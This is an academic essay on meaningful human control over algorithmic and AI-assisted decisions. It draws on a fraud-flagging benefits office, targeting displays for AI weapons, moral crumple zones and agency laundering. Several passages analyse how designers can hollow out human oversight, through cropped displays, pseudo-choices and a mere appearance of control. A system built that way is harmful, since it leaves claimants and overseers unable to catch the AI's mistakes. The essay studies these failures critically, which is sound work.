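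Personalised systems could take this further. In *Hypernudging and Predictive Design*, Simion (2025) discusses what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hypernudges, which use data about a person's behaviour to keep adjusting what she sees. Staff can learn about an ordinary default and complain because it stays the same, but Simion argues that a hypernudge is hard to detect and therefore hard to contest. Only experiments can show how much more strongly hypernudges affect people than ordinary nudges do.

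The result may also be unintended. The supplier might instruct its software to shorten the time spent on each claim. The software tries forty layouts and keeps the fastest, which puts attachments at the bottom of a long page. Letters then go unread, although no one decided that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm and several ways to classify it. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or say that such systems manipulate only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk's account seems to fit best. He holds that a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the person he influences. The supplier showed that disregard if it measured speed and never checked whether caseworkers still found the letters.

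### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom considers more directly whether a manipulator makes a difference to responsibility. He argues against the compatibilist view that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. He describes four versions of a murder, which McKenna (2014) summarises in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*.

1. **Remote control.** Neuroscientists created Professor Plum and use a radio-like device to produce his every state, moment by moment. They make him go through a process of reasoning that leads him to kill Ms White for selfish reasons.
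2. **Programming.** The neuroscientists can't control Plum directly, but they have programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the circumstances, this leads him to kill her.
3. **Upbringing.** Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him to reason in the same way when he was too young to resist.
4. **Ordinary life.** Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true, and he reasons and acts as before.

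In every version, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists set for responsibility. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire. He endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible under remote control. He then argues that no step from one version to the next introduces a relevant difference. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in ordinary life either, and that if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

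A compatibilist can reply that Plum may be responsible even under remote control, which McKenna calls the hard-line reply. He defends it by going through the four versions backwards, starting with the one where Plum has an ordinary life. In that version, Plum can feel remorse or pride and has a full history of moral development. The two sides disagree about whether such a person is responsible, so neither may assume an answer. If the four versions don't differ in any relevant way, it is also an open question whether Plum is responsible under remote control. McKenna claims only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility, which he thinks is enough to stop the argument.

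Pereboom answers that an open-minded person should let clear examples guide judgement of unclear ones, and that the neuroscientists provide clear examples. McKenna concedes that these examples carry some weight. But he points to people like Ann, whose childhood was dominated by a parent's long death during the brutal early days of chemotherapy, and who came to believe that life must not be wasted. Ann didn't choose the experience that formed her values, but she sees it as a source of her freedom, and most people would hold her responsible for what she does. Pereboom admits that this common reaction counts against his view.

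The soft-line reply is that manipulation differs from ordinary causation. In *The Soft-line Solution*, Demetriou concludes that Pereboom's argument, rather than compatibilism, is untenable. She and other critics worry that moment-by-moment control bypasses Plum's agency altogether. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends a similar reply. If Plum doesn't act at all under remote control, we can excuse him without excusing ordinary people. McKenna expects this reply to help only briefly, because an opponent can change the story so that Plum clearly does act.

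None of these positions supports the feeling about Hull. Pereboom and McKenna agree that replacing ordinary causes with a manipulator changes nothing relevant to responsibility. The soft-line critics find a difference, but in these versions it is what the neuroscientists do to Plum's agency, not the fact that they have a purpose. A red flag does far less to a caseworker. She keeps her values and nearly all of her beliefs, so we still have to ask whether the flag damaged her reasons-responsiveness that afternoon.

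### Adjusting a display until operators agree

Designers with good intentions can still reduce a person's control. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes this argument about weapons that use artificial intelligence. Armed forces test such a weapon together with its trained operators, as she thinks they should. If the combination isn't accurate enough, the developers often change the screen or the training until operators reliably accept what she calls the "right outcome". She questions how much control people exercise over a system whose developers have made it easy for people to do less and accept the machine's judgement.

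She imagines software that identifies legitimate targets better than people do. In testing, operators keep distrusting it when a target stands next to an object that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading information from the display, and operators then rely on the software much more often, and correctly.

These operators may not have lost anything. They were making a mistake about the bus, and people usually have more control when nobody misleads them. A teacher also rewrites an explanation until her pupils get the right answers, and we don't conclude that they understand nothing unless they can solve only the problems she practised with them. The developers knew during testing that the object wasn't a bus, but in the field the software would have to determine that before removing anything. If it misclassifies a real school bus as a harmless lookalike,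 it will remove the one thing that would have made an operator refuse.

A test can miss this. Suppose that the targeting officer's software makes 1,000 recommendations to strike, of which 950 are right. With the original display, officers accept 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They therefore approve 760 legitimate strikes and refuse 30 mistaken ones, deciding correctly in 790 cases.

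The developers try two new displays. A cropped display shows only the outlined building and a confidence score, without the surroundings that used to make officers hesitate. With this display, officers accept 96 per cent of the right recommendations but also 92 per cent of the wrong ones. A linked display keeps the surroundings and puts the latest report from every database beside the outline. With this one, officers still accept 96 per cent of the right recommendations, but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

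| Display | Right recommendations accepted (of 950) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 50) | Cases that end correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 760 | 20 | 790 |
| Cropped | 912 | 46 | 916 |
| Linked | 912 | 15 | 947 |
| No human check | 950 | 50 | 950 |

The cropped display produces 126 more correct results than the original, but it almost ends the human check, because officers now stop only 4 of the 50 mistaken strikes. The linked display improves both accuracy and the human check. Davidovic's suspicion is therefore justified for the cropped display but not for the linked one, although developers could have arrived at either by adjusting the screen until the results improved.

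If only accuracy mattered, it would even be better to remove the officer, since automatic approval gets 950 cases right. But measuring by accuracy treats a mistaken strike and a mistaken refusal as equally bad. Compared with the original display, the cropped one avoids 152 mistaken refusals and adds 26 mistaken strikes, so the original was better if a mistaken strike is more than about six times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The linked display is better than automatic approval if a mistaken strike is even 9 per cent worse than a mistaken refusal.

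Davidovic accepts that some systems may work better without a human approving each target. She thinks others, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition, perhaps shouldn't be used at all. She mainly fears that people will mistake the appearance of control for safety. The cropped display would encourage that mistake, because an officer still approves every strike and the test results have improved.

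### What a test of human control must measure

A test of control has to report separately how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. The two rates differ by 40 percentage points with the original display, 4 with the cropped one and 66 with the linked one. This contrast is hard to see in the override rate, because officers refuse about 4 per cent of all recommendations with the cropped display and about 7 per cent with the linked one.

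The test also needs enough errors to compare the displays with any confidence. In a trial of 100 recommendations, the software would make only about five, which is too few. Testers can plant more, as the medical experimenters did, but this may make officers unusually suspicious. Some planted errors should be of kinds the developers haven't already corrected for, such as a real school bus beside the target.

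Even a large difference between the two acceptance rates doesn't prove that the officers are using their own judgement. If a second program puts a warning light beside doubtful recommendations, the officers might just obey the light, as the physicians who saw traffic lights may have done. Testers can check this by keeping the recommendation and the light the same and changing the evidence. Half of the officers would see the building's file with the charity's report, and half would see it without. If both groups approve the strike equally often, the report isn't affecting their decisions, however accurate the results are overall. The officers should have only as much time as they would on duty.

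This test doesn't depend on why the developers chose a display. It would count against the cropped display even if they had wanted to save civilians.

### Nudges that help and nudges that assign duties

The linked display is itself a designed influence, and it leaves officers better able to respond to reasons. A nudge in a benefits office can do the same, such as a line above the flag that reads "One letter in this file has not been opened". Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges recommended by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, are of this kind, because they are transparent and correct a weakness instead of exploiting it.

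Even manipulation can sometimes help people act on their own decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy more than he undermines it. Still, it would have been better to help her without manipulation. An office can hardly defend manipulation on the same grounds when it could just as easily mention the unopened letter.

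In *Nudges and other moral technologies in the context of power*, Alfano and Robichaud defend nudges in a different way. They argue that many nudges engage a person's reasoning and values by prompting her to accept responsibility for something, in the sense of a duty rather than blame. For example, a university that sends poorer students partly completed application forms makes them more likely to enrol, and those who enrol have new duties, such as not plagiarising.

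This can empower people, but Alfano and Robichaud warn that it can also give them more than they can reasonably manage. They therefore ask whether the nudger has the standing to assign the duty and whether the other person is entitled to be left alone. A government may tell households how much energy their neighbours use, but it may not give voters ballots that are already filled in. Consent can settle doubtful cases. In 2010, voters in St Gallen, Switzerland, chose to move to greener electricity. The local utility then made a greener, slightly more expensive supply the default, though residents could still switch to a cheaper one.

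Alfano and Robichaud's account is less convincing when people accept a duty without noticing. They allow for this, and recommend that communities review who has taken on which duties so that people can hand them back. Before such a review, an unnoticed duty is hard to refuse, and the nudge that assigned it looks much like a hidden influence.

Suppose the benefits office adds a pre-ticked box labelled "I have read all attachments" beside the approval button. If caseworkers have ten minutes for each claim, the box may remind them to read the attachments. If they have only ninety seconds, the office is giving them a duty they can't perform and recording that they claimed to have performed it.

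## Advisers, institutions and shared responsibility

Before the benefits office bought its fraud software, its caseworkers relied on Okafor, an investigator with twenty years' experience reading claims, to tell them which ones looked suspicious. Suppose he was right about as often as the software, roughly one time in four. A caseworker who stopped payments on his advice would have made about as many mistakes as one who follows the software's red flags, but many people would find the caseworker who relied on Okafor easier to defend.

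### Asking a colleague and reading a score

Relying on either adviser can be reasonable. People take medicines their doctors recommend without being able to judge the trials, and a caseworker can't investigate every claim herself. But advice that is right one time in four, whether it comes from Okafor or the software, is a reason for her to open the file, not to stop the payment.

Okafor differs from the software in that the caseworker can question him, he can give his reasons, and other people can blame him if he was careless. We can vary these differences separately to see which affect her control. Suppose Okafor leaves a note saying "Stop payment" and goes on holiday. He is still open to blame and will have to explain himself when he gets back, but this afternoon his note helps her no more than the flag does. Now suppose the software prints "two changes of address in a year" under the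 flag. Nobody can sensibly blame the software, but the caseworker now has something to check, and the landlord's letter answers it.

So her control depends on getting reasons and being able to ask for them. Whether Okafor can be blamed mainly determines who else must answer for the mistake. Fear of blame could affect her control indirectly by making him more careful, but then his advice would be right more often, and we have assumed that it isn't.

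The philosopher Eva Schmidt argues in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* that people who decide with the help of AI need explanations if we are to hold them responsible. In her example, a company leaves the final decision about job applicants to a recruiter so that somebody can answer for it. An AI system recommends rejecting an applicant because she is a Black woman, but the recruiter doesn't know the reason. If he follows the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting her but not that he is discriminating against her, so Schmidt thinks we can't hold him responsible for the discrimination. If the system had explained its recommendation, he would have understood what he was doing and could have been to blame for it.

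Explanations also help when the decider and the adviser disagree. Suppose the caseworker reads the landlord's letter and believes it, but the flag is still red. The software may never have processed the letter, or it may have found that the same landlord has vouched for six other claimants at one address, which would make the letter suspicious. She can't tell which, so she can't judge whether her own reading is better. A one-line explanation or a short conversation with Okafor would tell her.

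The argument doesn't show that unexplained advice leaves her without control. She can still use the software's record, and when only one flag in four is right, a convincing letter should usually outweigh a flag. She needs an explanation most when the system is nearly always right and she suspects an exception. The explanation also has to be true, since faulty explanations can persuade people, as they did some physicians. Okafor might invent a respectable reason for a hunch, although she could ask him a follow-up question.

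People who judge such decisions from outside distinguish only slightly between human and artificial advisers. In the experiment in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had acted selfishly on advice from a person or an AI. They held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers, by about 2 points on a scale where individual answers typically lay about 25 points from the average. They punished decision-makers no less for following a person than for following an AI.

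The difference is larger when the AI is a teammate. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank loan team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing indicated which member had caused it. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They seemed to regard the AI as less free to act on its own. The studies were not preregistered, and all four concerned bank loans. Still, they suggest that when the office replaces Okafor, the caseworker loses someone whom others would have seen as partly responsible.

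### Quotas, forms and second opinions

An institution can change decisions without giving any advice. Suppose the caseworker has three hours for her thirty flagged claims. She needs five minutes to read a file and decide, so she can read all thirty in two and a half hours. Approving a stop without reading the file takes one minute. Then the office introduces a ten-minute form that staff must fill in whenever they refuse a stop. Because three in four flags are wrong, each file she reads now takes 12.5 minutes on average. She can read 13 files and must approve the stops on the other 17 without reading them, and about 13 of those 17 claimants will be honest.

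The form doesn't forbid any decision, and a manager could defend it as a way to make staff think before they overrule the system. But it adds work only when they overrule it. If the office instead asked for a one-minute note after every decision, the caseworker could read all thirty files and write all thirty notes in exactly three hours.

Quotas can have the same effect as the form. If the office counts only closed claims, approving a stop without reading the file counts as much as carefully refusing one. With the ten-minute form in place, a caseworker who reads her files closes about five claims an hour, while a colleague who approves everything closes sixty. Penalties can also give the caseworker a reason to approve stops, even for claimants she thinks are probably honest. For example, her manager might review every refused stop and reprimand staff when the claim turns out to be fraudulent,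 while wrongly stopped payments go to an appeals department in another city.

That reason is real, but it concerns her job rather than the claim. She can still recognise what the landlord's letter shows as well as before, and the penalty only makes it harder to act on it. On Brink's account, how far this excuses her depends on whether she had a reasonable alternative. Avoiding a reprimand is a poor excuse for cutting off someone's housing support, but avoiding the loss of her only income is a better one. A soldier under orders faces stronger pressure of the same kind.

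Institutions can also make people more responsive to reasons. A rule that caseworkers must open every attachment before stopping a payment is an external influence, and under it the caseworker would have seen the landlord's letter. Training can help if staff learn how their own decisions turned out. A caseworker who never hears about appeals could approve many wrong stops without learning how reliable the flag is. Douer and Meyer's students, who learned after every round whether they had been right, could at least tell a useful system from a poor one.

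Second opinions help most when they are independent. Suppose each of two caseworkers would find the decisive letter in 60 per cent of files. If both read every file separately, at least one will find it in 84 per cent. If the second sees the first's approvals and therefore opens only half of the approved files, the figure falls to 72 per cent, although the office still pays two people.

The rule about attachments and the ten-minute form are both outside influences, but they have opposite effects on whether the letter makes any difference. The baseline argument tends to obscure this by treating outside influences as a single quantity that an algorithm slightly increases.

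### Where the responsibility goes

By the time the caseworker stops an honest claim, many other people have contributed to the mistake. Such cases are often described as a problem of many hands. As Schmidt explains in the Lamarr Institute article, so many people may be involved in a bad outcome that it is often impossible to identify who is to blame. Perhaps the supplier tested its software in offices where staff handled ten claims a day, and did not know that the manager in this office would set thirty. The manager, unaware of the test conditions, might have chosen that number because the supplier had promised that the software would save time.

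Sometimes the only difficulty is finding out who did what, and better records would help. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which concerns technology for managing emergencies, gives the example of logs that record both a decision and what the operator could see when approving it. Such a log would show whether the landlord's letter was on the screen at 15.43. Records help less when each person knew too little to foresee the harm, since they would only confirm this.

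That possibility leads to the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that nobody can fully predict what a learning system will do, so there may be harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* defines the gap more loosely, as harm that nobody can attribute to any single identifiable agent. On that definition, a gap could exist even if five people were each partly to blame. Matthias's stricter definition is more useful because it distinguishes cases where many people share the blame from cases where nobody deserves any.

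Critics doubt that there are many gaps in the strict sense. *In the loop, out of sync*, a conference paper on how people assign blame for AI's mistakes, summarises the dispute. It reports Köhler and colleagues' argument that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. A person can be negligent without having predicted the particular harm. For example, a builder who leaves a trench uncovered is negligent even without knowing who will fall in. Even the strongest defenders of gaps accept that whether one arises depends on the context, and that it may not arise if humans keep meaningful control.

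The critics are right about the caseworker's office. Testing would have shown that three in four of the software's flags were wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that it would flag this particular claimant. A manager who knew the error rate and still gave staff too little time to read the files was reckless. If she never asked how often the flags were wrong, she was negligent.

A responsibility gap is more plausible if everyone was careful. Suppose that software makes one mistake in ten thousand claims and a caseworker reads the whole file, but a rare combination of innocent facts misleads both, and the claimant loses her home. She may feel wronged in a way that a flood victim does not, because people built the system and chose to use it on her. That may be a good reason to give her compensation and an explanation, and the office could owe her both even if nobody deserves blame.

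In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, who is wrongly blamed for a system they had limited control over.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Cooling water was draining through a valve that had stuck open. No instrument showed the operators the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, and a clogged filter helped start the accident. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on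 Human Error".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. She finds a similar pattern in coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft.

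The caseworker is in a similar position. The log shows her name beside the approval but not the names of the people who set her workload. But we can't judge from this similarity how much blame she deserves, or whether any of it is misplaced, without knowing how much control she had. If she could have opened the letter in two clicks, she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She becomes a crumple zone to the extent that people blame her for more than not opening the letter, for example for the software's error rate.

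The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* give some evidence that people do this. Participants read about an AI system that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who then died. In the first experiment, with 260 people, they blamed a nurse about equally whether she had to authorise each of the system's decisions or could merely intervene, and much less if she had no part in them. The second, with 520 people, also varied the system's design. In some versions, the system did not respond to the reasons that mattered, and nobody understood its limits. Participants then blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but their blame of the nurse hardly changed. Blaming her about as much would be unfair if the bad design had made it harder for her to notice the mistake, but otherwise they had no reason to blame her less.

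In a moral crumple zone, nobody need have intended to shift the blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe people who use a process or a technology to avoid answering for their own decisions. They say that someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. They ensure that another person, process or system plays a causal part in it.
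3. They suggest that this other party has relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. They thereby obscure how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of events for which they are responsible.

In one of their examples, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without angering those who teach it. He appoints a committee that he knows will vote to abolish it, and when colleagues complain, he says the committee decided. Another head might foresee the same vote but appoint the committee because he believes departments should govern themselves democratically. He has not laundered anything, because he owes his colleagues only an explanation of why he let a committee decide, and he can give it honestly.

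Suppose that the manager of the benefits office wants to cut housing payments by a tenth. She asks the supplier to lower the threshold for a red flag until enough claims meet it. When claimants complain, she tells them that a neutral system found a risk of fraud and that a trained caseworker reviewed it. Both statements may be true, but they hide her decision. If she had published the threshold and her reasons for choosing it, she would have delegated the work without laundering her agency. The caseworker could also launder her agency by stopping a claimant's payment because she disliked him and telling him that the computer had flagged him.

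Laundering is therefore the opposite of a responsibility gap, because someone is responsible but has made that hard for others to see. An inquiry that accepted the manager's story might report a gap or blame the caseworker. An inquiry could test the story by asking who chose the threshold and what they expected it to do.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Finding that a manager was also at fault does not necessarily reduce the blame a caseworker deserves, although people often speak of sharing or shifting blame as if each harm came with a fixed amount. Suppose two caseworkers each carelessly order a stop on the same claim on the same afternoon. Neither knows about the other, and either order would have been enough. If the amount of blame were fixed, each would deserve half as much as she would have deserved alone, merely because a colleague was careless too, which is hard to believe.

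The idea that blame is a fixed sum looks more plausible when one person's conduct makes another's mistake more likely. If a designer moved the attachments to the bottom of a long page, the caseworker seems less to blame for missing the letter. But her excuse, like that of the caseworkers in Hull, is that the letter was hard to notice, whatever the designer intended. If emails later showed that he had hidden the letters deliberately, he would deserve more blame, but she would not deserve any less.

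The case is harder if a stop requires two signatures, because neither caseworker then causes the whole harm alone, and each is arguably less responsible for it. Any such reduction would depend on how much each contributed, since a faulty machine could have supplied the second signature without changing what the first caseworker did. An inquiry should therefore assess each person's control and knowledge separately, and the results need not add up to a fixed total.

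Compensation is different because the claimant's loss is a definite amount. If she lost $100,000, a court may divide that sum between the supplier and the office, so whatever one pays reduces what the other owes. But what each pays need not match its share of the fault. Under the American rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover all her damages from a defendant who was only 1 per cent at fault.

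Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people divide fault in this way. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The participants divided 100 per cent of the fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

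Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim, rather than the company, in 27 to 73 per cent of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated it. This could cost victims their compensation, because under the strictest American rule, a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. The caseworker's claimant could suffer similarly if people who can't blame the software decide that she should have reported her moves sooner.

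Because the answers had to total 100 per cent, the experiment can't show whether people would treat blame as a fixed sum without that requirement. Other results are mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. In the hospital experiment, by contrast, the board's blame rose and the nurse's did not fall. Participants who read about the developer may have had good reason to rate the user lower, if the story suggested that a careless developer had left the user with less control over what happened.

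### Feeling responsible and being responsible

So far the judgments have mostly come from onlookers. In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues instead asked the people in charge. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In each video, an alarm announced an emergency, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. A simulated AI had greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

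In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it. Those with a single action felt clearly less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

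The groups' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly either, so participants who felt less responsible did not simply pass their share to the developer. The results for the AI are less clear. According to the abstract, ratings of its responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash, but participants with six actions felt more responsible for it than those with one, presumably because they thought another choice might have saved the drone. Such feelings are therefore poor evidence of actual responsibility. A driver may feel terrible guilt about hitting a child who ran out too late for her to stop, while a caseworker who had plenty of time to read a file may feel none because "the system decided".

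Computer systems don't always make people feel less responsible. In two of the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants imagined that they belonged to the loan team. When their partner was an AI, they accepted about 7 more points of responsibility in one study and 10 in the other, although the story gave them no reason to think the mistake was theirs. A third study compared participants' judgments of themselves and of others, and found a similar increase for both. The drone overseers had lost their choice of action, while the loan officers still had theirs, which may explain why the effects were opposite.

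Feelings of responsibility could still affect the next decision. For example, a caseworker who feels answerable for a wrong stop might open more letters the following day. The drone experiment did not test this. The group that felt least responsible made the best decisions in the first nine rounds, but only because the AI offered them only the correct action. If the AI had made mistakes, they could only have rejected its choice, and in the experiment they did that in just 22 of 700 decisions, or about 3 per cent.

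Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which look like options but can't improve the outcome. In the final round, people with two useless actions felt about as responsible as people with six, which suggests this could work well. A benefits office might get the same result by adding a second button, marked "Approve with reservations", that stops the payment just as the first one does.

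## What human control is for, and how much influence defeats it

Whether a caseworker has enough control depends on what her control is for. An influence that makes it inadequate for one purpose may leave it adequate for another. If she can click "Approve with reservations" but the payment stops anyway, the button does nothing for a claimant whose letter nobody has read. It might still reassure the public, and it might help a court find someone to hold liable.

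### Tracking and tracing

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons, but his group said little about what it meant (Wood 2026, *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built a theory of it from Fischer and Ravizza's view that a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend that process beyond the person, so in the benefits office it includes the software and the screen as well as the caseworker.

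Their first condition, tracking, requires the whole arrangement to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief tracks the facts, so that she would not hold it if it were false. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Fraud software has the same fault if it flags people for having moved twice, merely because many past fraudsters had also moved.

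The caseworker can make up for this fault. Suppose she continues the payment when the landlord's letter explains the moves and stops it when the letter turns out to be forged. The office then tracks the difference between honesty and fraud, even though the software alone doesn't. If she approves stopping the payment in both cases, the office doesn't track that difference either. The office can make occasional mistakes and still track it, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask only for a reasonable level of reliability, which may vary by use.

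The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that three flags in four are wrong, but assume that the office will answer for any mistakes. The manager knows that she will have to answer for them, but believes that the flags are nearly always right. Nobody has both pieces of understanding, so the condition fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between a weapon's programmers and the commanders who use it. They think it arguably creates a responsibility gap, though the manager in this example may simply have been negligent.

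Neither condition requires freedom from influence. The theory is compatibilist, so outside causes don't in themselves remove a person's control. The office can still distinguish honest claims from fraudulent ones when a flag prompts the caseworker to open a file or a colleague talks her out of a hunch.

Under the theory, a system may be under meaningful human control if it follows the reasons of designers or legislators rather than the caseworker's own. If a statute fixed every payment so exactly that the caseworker only had to type in the numbers, the legislature would control the result, rather than her. An inquiry could therefore find that the system was under meaningful human control and still have no grounds for blaming her.

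Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and "strong nudging" among the influences that defeat control on this theory, because a person under such influence responds to somebody else's reasons and not to her own. They don't say how strong a nudge has to be. The red flag in Hull would qualify if it made caseworkers serve the supplier's wish for more stopped payments regardless of what was in the files. Nudges seem to have little effect on average, so a colour alone probably wouldn't do that.

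Deliberate deference is different. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin knows the coin is random, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think she must answer for the outcome. The same goes for a caseworker who decides on Monday to approve every red flag that week. If she knows how often the flags are wrong, her policy satisfies tracing. But it violates tracking, because no letter can now change the result.

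Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps his office at the temperature he finds comfortable and that he can adjust only early in the morning. A colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is coming to a meeting. Wood forgets to change the setting, and because he is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room. The thermostat has failed to respond to a moral reason, yet Wood thinks it was under his control all along and he neglected his colleague. Likewise, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and uses it with gross negligence.

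One could reply that Wood and the thermostat together were able to respond to the colleague's illness until the morning deadline passed. Still, the example shows that people can exercise control in advance by limiting what a system may do. The manager of a benefits office could rule that no stop takes effect for a week, or that the software may never recommend a stop for a claimant in hospital. Such limits would protect claimants however strongly the flag influenced the caseworker at 15.43.

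### What each purpose asks of the caseworker

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, complains that people who call for human control rarely say what they want it for. She distinguishes five purposes and argues that they require different people to exercise control, at different points in the process, with different information.

Safety is the most familiar purpose of human control. A human check serves it if the human and the system together make fewer or less serious mistakes than the system alone, and Davidovic thinks that only testing can show where to place the human. Even a caseworker who is strongly influenced by the system can improve safety. Suppose that of the 65 flagged claims in the earlier example, she approves all 16 correct stops and 44 of the 49 mistaken ones. She has followed the flag in 60 of the 65 cases, but her five refusals let honest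 claimants keep their housing support. Her check becomes useless for safety if she never refuses a mistaken stop, or if the fraud she lets through does as much harm as her refusals prevent.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they didn't respond, to start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent in cases a human had reviewed.

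The reviewers may have received cases with a smaller share of false accusations, so this may be weaker evidence for human review than it looks. Suppose they had started with 100 accusations, 93 of them false, and had upheld all seven true ones. An error rate of 44 per cent would then mean that they upheld only five or six false ones and caught about 94 per cent of the program's mistakes. Few participants in the experiments on automated advice came close to that.

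How easily influence defeats responsibility, Davidovic's second purpose, depends on whether the responsibility is legal or moral. A legislature can make the software's owner liable for every mistaken stop, however much the flag influenced the caseworker. Moral responsibility is easier to defeat, because the caseworker isn't a fitting target of blame if the flag left her unable to respond to the letter. She also needs to know enough to be blamed. Davidovic thinks that whoever answers for a decision should have enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. If the office never told the caseworker that three flags in four were wrong, that omission may excuse her more than the colour of the flag does. But being able to explain a decision isn't enough for responsibility, since we can't blame a program that shows why the software flagged a claim.

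Dignity is harder to define. Some writers think that letting a machine decide something important about a person disrespects her, however accurate the machine is, because it treats her as a mere collection of data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that a human can prevent this. On the stronger version, human involvement is itself a form of respect. But a caseworker who clicked "approve" without reading anything would then be showing respect, which is hard to believe. On the weaker version, human involvement matters because a human can consider the claimant's circumstances and hear her side.

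The weaker version allows a lot of influence. A caseworker can meet it while agreeing with the flag 99 times in 100, as long as she gives each claimant's letter a real chance to change her mind. If the flag stops her from considering the letter at all, she fails the claimant, even when the flag is right. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, disputes that automated decisions threaten dignity and calls that view "neo-Luddite".

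Democratic engagement and consent shift control from the caseworker to the people the system judges. They need to understand the process well enough to accept it, reject it or challenge a particular result. The flag's influence on the caseworker hardly matters here if the claimant learns that the software flagged her because she had moved twice, and can answer with the landlord's letter. A caseworker who ignored the flag but gave no reasons for stopping the payment would serve this purpose worse. In Michigan, MIDAS sent its questionnaires to electronic mailboxes that people often didn't check, so many of the accused had no real chance to reply. Influence that is hidden from claimants also defeats this purpose, for example when a manager secretly lowers the threshold for a red flag.

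Institutional stability, the fifth purpose, may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic suggests that a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle could make pedestrians trust the vehicle more without making it safer. Offices have a similar incentive to keep a person involved. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people found decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved. A caseworker who approves every flag without reading it would serve this purpose well until the public found out. Davidovic leaves open whether the purpose is a good one. It seems a bad one when the public would lose trust if it learned the facts, because the office is then using the caseworker to mislead the people she is supposed to protect.

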